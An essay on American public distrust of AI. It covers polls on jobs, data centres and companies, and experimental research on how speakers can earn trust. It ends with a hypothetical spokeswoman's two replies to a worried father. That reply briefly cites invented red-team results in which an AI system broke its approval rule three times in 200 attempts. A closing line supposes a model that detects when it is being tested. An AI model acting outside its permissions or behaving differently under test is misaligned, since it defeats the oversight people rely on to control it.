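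Concerns about money and work explain pessimism about AI better than dismissive talk does. In YouGov's May poll, 74% of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their families depended on were pessimistic about its long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who weren't worried at all. Nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was unlikely to bring economic gains for everyone, and 69% of them were pessimistic. Among people who thought shared gains were likely, 55% were optimistic.

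Americans became more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs as they became more pessimistic about AI in general. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, while Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm rose by 11 points. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters said AI was a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition and 60% for illegal immigration. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. He has good reason to worry whether or not he has heard anyone mock fears about AI.

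These links don't prove that fear for jobs causes pessimism about AI. Someone who dislikes AI for another reason may be more likely to believe that it will put people out of work. Personal worry is also less common than the national figures suggest, since only 30% of employed people in March were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Pessimism about AI is also different from distrust of the people who make it. The figure on shared gains comes closest to measuring trust, because people who think the rewards will go to a few may also doubt that the companies wish them well.

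Growing anger about data centres is the best-documented change of 2026. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its surveys, so it could measure changes in individuals as well as in averages. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 11.8 points in four months (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Opponents mostly cite practical problems that a more respectful reply about extinction would not solve. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those opposed to a local data centre cited electricity costs, 64% cited water use and 41% cited noise.

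But while opposition to data centres rose sharply, the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 2.4 points, which is well within the margin of error. People seem able to oppose a data centre in their town without thinking any worse of AI in general. Data centres may therefore explain why protests are growing and why some people resent the companies behind them, but they don't seem to explain pessimism about the technology.

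Companies' conduct is another likely cause. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of adults were worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. In March, 76% told Quinnipiac that businesses weren't open enough about their use of AI, about the same as the year before. In the Singapore experiment, companies that explained their technology got higher grades, which suggests that openness matters to people.

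Specific incidents probably explain less of the distrust than their seriousness would suggest. Most people in the Engagious focus groups in August had never heard of the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't have lowered their trust. The attack could have lowered trust by late September, when it had been in the news for weeks. Complaints about Anthropic's slow disclosure of its own incidents came later, after Quinnipiac had published its 74% figure, so they can't have affected it.

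Some of the distrust may have little to do with AI. In the October poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 73% of voters saw large corporations as a threat to American workers, and people who think this are unlikely to make an exception for OpenAI. Many people distrust politicians too. According to Labow, 39% of adults said neither party could do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Stewart, the teacher, thought everyone in Washington was working only for themselves.

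Dismissive talk could still make each of these problems worse. Someone who fears for their job may trust a company even less after hearing its spokesman call such fears hysterical. But the grievance would exist without the remark, and judging by the polls, grievances about work, money and corporate behaviour are far more common than awareness of particular insults. Dismissive talk is a more plausible cause of the complaint that officials don't take AI seriously, though inaction seems to matter more there too.

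### Is low trust a mistake?

Some people in the industry think that the public distrusts AI because nobody has explained it properly. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, for instance, wants companies to describe much better how AI will benefit families. If he is right, people who know more about AI should be less worried. Quinnipiac's March poll, which asked people how much they felt they knew, supports only half of this:

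| How much people felt they knew about AI | Very or somewhat excited | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 44% | 50% |
| A good amount | 44% | 39% |
| Just some | 37% | 35% |
| Hardly anything | 12% | 31% |

People who felt they knew a great deal about AI were much more excited about it than people who felt they knew hardly anything, but they were also more likely to be very concerned. People estimated their own knowledge, and those who are excited or frightened may read more about AI. Still, the figures give no reason to think that explaining the benefits better would remove the concern. Ng's view that the industry has to deserve trust is more convincing, because it doesn't assume that the public is mistaken.

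Some of the public's distrust matches what AI leaders say. Amodei has warned that AI agents could do enormous damage within a year, and he thinks the government should be able to block the training or release of dangerous models. Anyone who agrees with him has a good reason not to leave safety to the companies. The White House's September accord was voluntary, and 商傳媒 reported that it set no consequences for companies that broke it.

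Most Americans want someone to check AI companies' work. In September, Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9% opposed it. On another question, about the pace of development, 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. People can reasonably hold these views without thinking that AI leaders are dishonest, just as they can support restaurant inspections without thinking that cooks are dishonest.

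The public also doesn't seem hostile to AI across the board. Annenberg asked people about AI's likely effects over ten years in 13 areas. For medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one, while for personal privacy 6% expected a positive effect and 69% a negative one. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research something rose from 37% to 51%. Most still thought they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever, which is sensible given how often chatbots make things up.

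Distrust can be reasonable on average but have little basis in a particular case. About a quarter of the people in Annenberg's summer survey had heard little or nothing about AI, and some of the 45% who have no trust in AI leaders probably couldn't name one. A person who distrusts every company equally can't reward the one that delays a risky model or publishes its failures. That weakens a company's incentive to do either, especially if less careful rivals are trusted just as much and release their products first.

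## Which ways of answering worried people work better?

A reply to a worried person can aim to build her trust in the speaker, encourage her to take part in the debate, inform her or ease her worry. These aims often conflict. A mother who hears that her son's chatbot failed a safety test will be better informed and probably more worried, and her trust in the person who told her may grow. A reassuring lie would leave her calmer but misinformed, and she might trust the liar just as much until she found out.

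Reducing worry is a poor aim on its own, because how much people should worry depends on how big the danger is. Raising trust is also a poor aim unless the speaker deserves it. A useful check is therefore whether a careless company could use a method as successfully as a careful one. If it could, the method may still be polite, but it won't help people decide whom to believe.

Researchers have tested several promising methods in randomised experiments, but on subjects such as unemployment figures, vaccines and immigration, so the results apply to AI only by analogy. Surveys have asked people what they want from AI companies, but what people say they want is at best indirect evidence of what works.

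### Admitting uncertainty

Many officials fear that people will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first experiment, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

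Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the source by only 0.03 standard deviations, while the vague wording lowered it by 0.21. Trust in the number itself fell by 0.15 with a range and by 0.55 with the vague wording. The vague wording probably did more damage because people learned from it that the number might be wrong, but not how wrong. It also made the number seem much more uncertain than the range did.

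The researchers then ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers rated a story about unemployment. Those who read that the rate was 3.9%, and probably between 3.7% and 4.1%, noticed the uncertainty but trusted the statisticians about as much as other readers did. Giving a range doesn't seem to reduce trust on more contentious subjects either. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted a migration figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty around it. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, and again found that a range did not reduce trust in the source.

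So a speaker can be honest about the margin of error with almost no loss of trust, but shouldn't expect to gain any. However, these experiments covered facts about the past and present. How often a chatbot gave dangerous advice in last month's tests is that kind of fact, but the chance that AI escapes human control in the next 20 years is a forecast, and people generally dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future.

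A careless company could also misuse a range. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some people and doubled it for others, with no significant difference in how uncertain the number seemed. Without context, readers apparently can't tell a wide range from a narrow one. A company that finds its chatbot gives dangerous advice in between 1 and 60 of every 10,000 conversations should therefore add that 60 would be terrible.

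### Arrogance costs more than humility earns

Intellectual humility means knowing that your own beliefs might be limited or wrong. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,034 Americans. In two of the experiments, people read an article about an invented scientist. In one version a colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something", and in another that she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". A control version had neither remark. Participants then rated the scientist's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale covering expertise, goodwill and integrity.

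| How the article described the scientist | Researcher on long COVID | Researcher on talking across political divides |
|---|---|---|
| Humble | 6.43 | 6.46 |
| No description | 6.17 | 5.98 |
| Arrogant | 5.62 | 5.33 |

Arrogance lowered the scientist's rating by 0.55 points in one experiment and 0.65 in the other. Humility raised it by 0.26 and 0.48, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant. The scientist's manner also affected behaviour in a later experiment, where people read about a climate scientist who recommended eating more plants. When the scientist was humble, 36% asked for information on changing their diet, compared with 21% when the scientist was arrogant.

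Scientists usually can't rely on a colleague to vouch for their humility, so in the last experiment 679 people read an interview in which the scientist spoke for herself. She discussed the limits of her methods, the limits of her results, or her own fallibility, such as having changed her mind. None of these reliably led readers to rate her as more trustworthy than a neutral interview did. Her rating in the neutral version was already 6.05 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

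Talking about limits did lower belief in her research, from 5.39 out of 7 to 5.02 when she described the limits of her methods and 4.89 when she described the limits of her results. Admitting that she had changed her mind did not (5.32). Koetke and colleagues call the drop a backfire, which is right if the aim is to persuade. But if the aim is accurate belief, people should believe a study a little less once they know its weaknesses. The same choice between persuading and informing people came up in the vaccine experiments, where openness about side effects lowered acceptance somewhat but raised trust.

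AI executives start with far less trust than scientists, so humility might help them more than it helps scientists, or people might see it as a performance. A specific admission such as "in March I told you this couldn't happen, and I was wrong" is much harder to fake than a general one such as "we don't have all the answers," because anyone can look up what the executive said in March.

### Affirming a concern before correcting an error

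Dawn Holford, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bristol, and her colleagues developed a method for doctors whose patients have heard something false about a vaccine. It has four steps:

1. The doctor asks open questions and listens for the reason behind the objection, such as a distrust of drug companies.
2. She affirms whatever she honestly can, for example that drug companies have sometimes behaved badly.
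3. She explains why the specific claim is wrong, without attacking the distrust behind it.
4. She gives the facts about the vaccine.

Stephan Lewandowsky, one of the researchers, says in the University of Bristol's *Pioneering research reveals empathetic communication can help overcome vaccine hesitancy* that affirming people's deeply held attitudes makes them comfortable enough to take in a correction. In four online experiments, 2,545 people, most of them doubtful about vaccines, judged simulated replies from health professionals. Participants supported the correction much more when the professional affirmed their concerns first. They also trusted professionals more when the correction was tailored to the patient's reasons. Affirming concerns and tailoring corrections had only small effects on whether people accepted vaccines.

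A test in real medical practices gave weaker results. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață et al., 2025) involved 30 Romanian family doctors and 334 patients hesitant about the flu or HPV vaccine. Some doctors learned Holford's method, others learned motivational interviewing, and the rest had no training. In motivational interviewing, the doctor draws out the patient's own reasons for a change and offers information with permission, but doesn't try to refute anything.

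After adjusting for patients' initial willingness to be vaccinated and for differences between doctors, the researchers estimated final willingness at 6.24 with Holford's method and 5.46 without training, a statistically significant difference. Before adjustment, willingness rose by 1.79 points with her method and 0.43 without training, but her method's patients had started out much less willing and so had further to rise. The groups did not differ reliably in their attitudes to vaccines, their remaining doubts or their satisfaction with the doctor.

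Patients may have been similarly satisfied because the untrained doctors also sat down with them for an unusually long talk. Those doctors reported that patients were delighted to be heard. The extra time may have provided some of the benefit that the researchers hoped the technique would provide. Fasce and colleagues measured satisfaction, not trust, so the evidence that affirmation raises trust comes from the online experiments.

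Holford told Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, that people could use these tools with friends and family too. Using them for AI is harder to justify, because the doctor knows that the patient is mistaken, whereas a spokesman who tries to "correct" a fear of losing control of AI may himself be wrong. The method better suits a definite error, such as a father's belief that the homework chatbot on his daughter's laptop can read the messages on her phone. A teacher can agree that he is right to care who reads her messages, and then show him which permissions the program has.

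The Romanian doctors noticed an uncomfortable side to both methods, which they tended to compare in interviews to sales techniques or to ways of "manipulating" patients in the right direction. That is tolerable when the direction really is right and the doctor gains little from it. But a company could train its spokesmen in the same steps to defend a dangerous product. Affirmation therefore works no better for careful companies than for careless ones unless it is followed by something people can check.

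### Listening changes how people see the listener

Good listening means paying attention, understanding what the other person means, and showing that you wish them well, whether or not you agree. *Listening to understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it softens disagreements in four experiments with Jewish and Muslim participants in Israel. Participants watched or took part in conversations where the listener disagreed with them and listened well, moderately or badly. Good listening made speakers' attitudes less extreme and made them see their views as more similar to the listener's.

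The researchers propose that people who feel comfortable with a listener stop defending themselves and start examining their own opinions. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers varied the listening but only measured comfort and self-examination. The conversations were also rather artificial, with no natural back-and-forth.

A less extreme view isn't necessarily more accurate. Someone who thinks AI will certainly kill everyone has good reason to become less sure. But a person who lowers her estimate from 5% to 1% because someone listened kindly has learned nothing about AI. Another limitation is that Itzchakov and colleagues measured attitudes rather than trust.

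*Listen for a change?*, a larger American experiment, tested listening separately from persuasion. Professional canvassers spoke with 1,485 people by video for about ten minutes each about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened carefully and without judging. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effect was still present five weeks later. Careful listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about the subject, but the story worked just as well without it.

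This result is disappointing for a company that wants to change people's minds. It is more encouraging for anyone who cares about trust, because trusting someone is much closer to thinking well of them than to agreeing with them. It also suggests that a spokesman can listen properly without giving up his case or arguing it covertly.

Who is speaking may matter more than tone or technique. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 people in Britain and the United States that varied several features of a counterargument, including how respectful it was. Only the speaker's party affected political polarisation, which was lower when the speaker belonged to the reader's own party. Polarisation isn't the same as trust, and a rude reply may still hurt. But a Republican farmer who worries about AI might be more receptive to a Republican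 neighbour who knows the subject than to a courteous executive in San Francisco.

### Deliberation, and what people want to discuss

Public deliberation extends listening, which usually involves two people, to a larger group. Organisers invite a cross-section of the public, give them balanced information, let them question experts who disagree, and have them discuss the issue in small groups. They hope people will become better informed and see the eventual decision as legitimate.

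The Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had some of these features, but the organisers asked people about risk rather than trust. To find out whether deliberation builds trust in AI companies or regulators, organisers would need to ask participants about trust before and after the discussion, and ask the same questions of similar people who did not take part. Otherwise, a change in trust caused by a frightening news story that week could be mistaken for an effect of the discussion.

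Discussions with worried people should let them talk about more than the technology. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. On average, respondents wanted future debate about AI policy to spend 57% of its time on the science and 42% on the public's values. An expert who answers every worry with test results would therefore leave out much of what people want to discuss. For example, a parent may accept that a companion chatbot is safe but still think a child's closest confidant shouldn't be a product.

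A company still dismisses people if it invites 200 of them to spend a weekend deliberating on plans it has already settled. It can guard against the suspicion that it has done so by saying in advance which decision is still open and by publicly answering every recommendation, including the ones it rejects.

### The worry people actually have

None of these methods helps much if the speaker answers the wrong worry. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared six themes by showing 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each theme. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would do most and least to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

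Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children were close behind and were the most consistent, since all three of them did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were modestly appealing, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it was fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

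This method ranks the themes but doesn't measure how many people would act. Someone who would sign a petition on all six themes still has to call one of them the weakest. Wording also affects the results. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, pulled down the result for the whole mental health theme.

The ranking also doesn't measure trust. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to press for regulation, and a message can achieve that by making people trust AI companies less. "They're gambling with your children" might quickly fill a petition. Someone who wants to deserve a parent's trust has to find out what she fears and answer it truthfully, even if the answer leaves her with no wish to sign anything.

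The study is still useful for guessing what a worried person may have in mind. In an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 69% of parents worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about a friendship with one. A company that answers these parents with an essay on superintelligence has not addressed their worry. But a ranking of the whole public's concerns does not justify changing the subject. If the woman at the meeting asks about losing control of AI, and the spokesman replies that most people care more about jobs, he is using a statistic to tell her that she is distracting from real problems.

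Even a worry about jobs can mean several things. In focus groups, people worried about respect and being replaceable as well as pay. They often cared deeply about AI and work but rarely connected the issue with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A company that responds by offering an online course may only reinforce that belief.

### Promises that people can check

People can't tell a careful company from a careless one by a sentence such as "we take safety very seriously", because both will say it. As an invented example, suppose half of all companies are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones but only 20% of the careless ones would publish an outside team's full test results. The statement leaves the chance that a company is careful at 50%, but that chance rises to 80% if the company publishes its results and falls to 20% if it refuses.

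The main advantage of checkable commitments over a good manner is that they can raise trust in the companies that deserve it and lower trust in the others. To work, a commitment has to state what the company will do, by what date, and who will check. "We will report serious incidents" is weak. People could more easily hold a company to "We will publish every incident in which a system acted outside its permissions, within 30 days, and an outside auditor will have access to our logs." The delay before Anthropic told the government about its incidents in October would have been easier to judge against a fixed deadline.

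Several surveys suggest that the public wants something like this. In March 2026, Just Capital, an American organisation that ranks companies on how responsibly they behave, asked 2,012 adults to rank AI issues. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* lists the top three as preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. In the University of Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues, people asked which principles should guide AI research favoured safety, transparency and accountability.

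Companies have been slow to respond, even in what they publish. Just Capital examined what 110 companies disclose about AI. Six of them run the largest data centres, and most of the rest already scored well for responsible business. Only 37% of the 110 published any principles for responsible AI. Sixteen companies mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation, 27 human oversight, and 37 customers' privacy. Publishing a principle doesn't show that a company follows it, and even fewer companies may let outsiders check.

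Spending and notice periods are easier to verify than statements of principle. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) found that 59% of the public thought companies should spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on safety, while 54% of corporate leaders thought up to 5% was enough. It also found that 64% of the public called advance notice of AI-driven workforce changes critical, but only 27% of the leaders said their companies gave it. A promise of six months' notice would be a better answer to a worker who fears for her job than a speech about the industries of the future.

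These figures have some weaknesses. The 1,000 members of the public in the second survey all used AI or were interested in it, so the most hostile people were probably missing, and there were only 105 corporate leaders. More importantly, people don't always know what would change their minds. Someone who tells a pollster that she wants transparency may never read a transparency report, or may read it and trust the company less because of what she finds.

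In the Singapore experiment, imaginary companies got higher grades when they were open, which provides some evidence beyond stated preferences. The strong support for independent safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll is more relevant, but it doesn't show that people would trust a company that met them. The stronger reason to make checkable commitments is that an independent test can find a fault before a child does, even if the test does nothing for the company's reputation.

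### One worried father and two honest replies

A father tells an AI company's spokeswoman that he keeps reading about AI systems escaping control and wonders why his 14-year-old son should bother with his exams. She says, "That's science fiction. It's just autocomplete, and the doomers have been wrong about everything so far. He'll be fine." She could answer him properly without pretending to agree, and what she should say depends on what she believes. All the facts and figures in the replies below are invented.

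Suppose she thinks the risk is small. She might say, "I'd be upset if my daughter saw no point in her exams, so I understand why you're asking. Are you mainly worried about the systems getting out of control, or about whether your son will find work?" If he says control, she can continue: "Then I disagree with you. Our systems need a person's approval to do anything outside the test network. An outside team tried 200 times to get one to break that rule and succeeded three times. Allowing for luck, the real figure is probably between one and nine in 200. I'd told people it would be zero, and I was wrong. Each time, a separate program shut the system down within seconds. I'd put the chance of a disaster we can't undo at less than 1 in 1,000 in your son's lifetime, though that's my judgement and nobody can measure it. The team's full report is on our website, and they'll test the next model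 before we release it."

Suppose instead that she thinks the risk is large. After asking the same question, she might say, "It worries me too, and I work there. I think there's a 5% to 20% chance that we permanently lose control of an AI system in his lifetime. That's a judgement, and people I respect think it's far too high. But I disagree with you about the exams. Even by my estimate, he'll most likely grow up in a world where he needs to know things. Two years ago I said companies could be left to test their own systems, but now I think outsiders should be able to stop a release. My company has agreed to outside tests, but not to giving outsiders that power. There's a public consultation on it until March, if you'd like to tell them what you think."

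| What she changed | Finding behind the change | Where the finding may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| She drops "doomers" and the scorn | Arrogance cost scientists more than half a point of trust in the experiments by Koetke and colleagues | She represents a company, and people trust scientists more to begin with |
| She affirms his concern for his son before disagreeing | Vaccine-hesitant people gave corrections more support after a health professional affirmed their concerns | Those people had their facts wrong, and he may not |
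| She asks which worry he means | Jobs and children ranked far above existential risk for Trippenbach and colleagues | They measured what would make people act, and only on average |
| She gives a range for the test result | A range barely affected trust in the source for van der Bles and colleagues | Her estimates for his son's lifetime are forecasts, which they did not test |
| She admits that she was wrong before | Scientists who did this seemed humbler, and people believed their research about as much | It did not reliably raise trust |
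| She points to outside tests | Safety and human control came top in the March survey by Just Capital | People said they wanted these things, which doesn't show that a test would win them over |

The replies could have opposite effects on his worry. If he already thought disaster was certain, either might calm him a little. If he had only a vague unease, the second could easily keep him awake. That doesn't make it the worse reply, provided she has good grounds for her estimate. He can also challenge both replies, perhaps by asking who paid the outside team or what happens when a model can detect that it's being tested.

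Each reply takes about a minute, but a spokeswoman on a crowded stage may have ten seconds. She can still say, "I don't think so, and you can read the outside team's report on our website." That leaves out nearly everything in the table, but the questioner learns what she thinks and where to check it.
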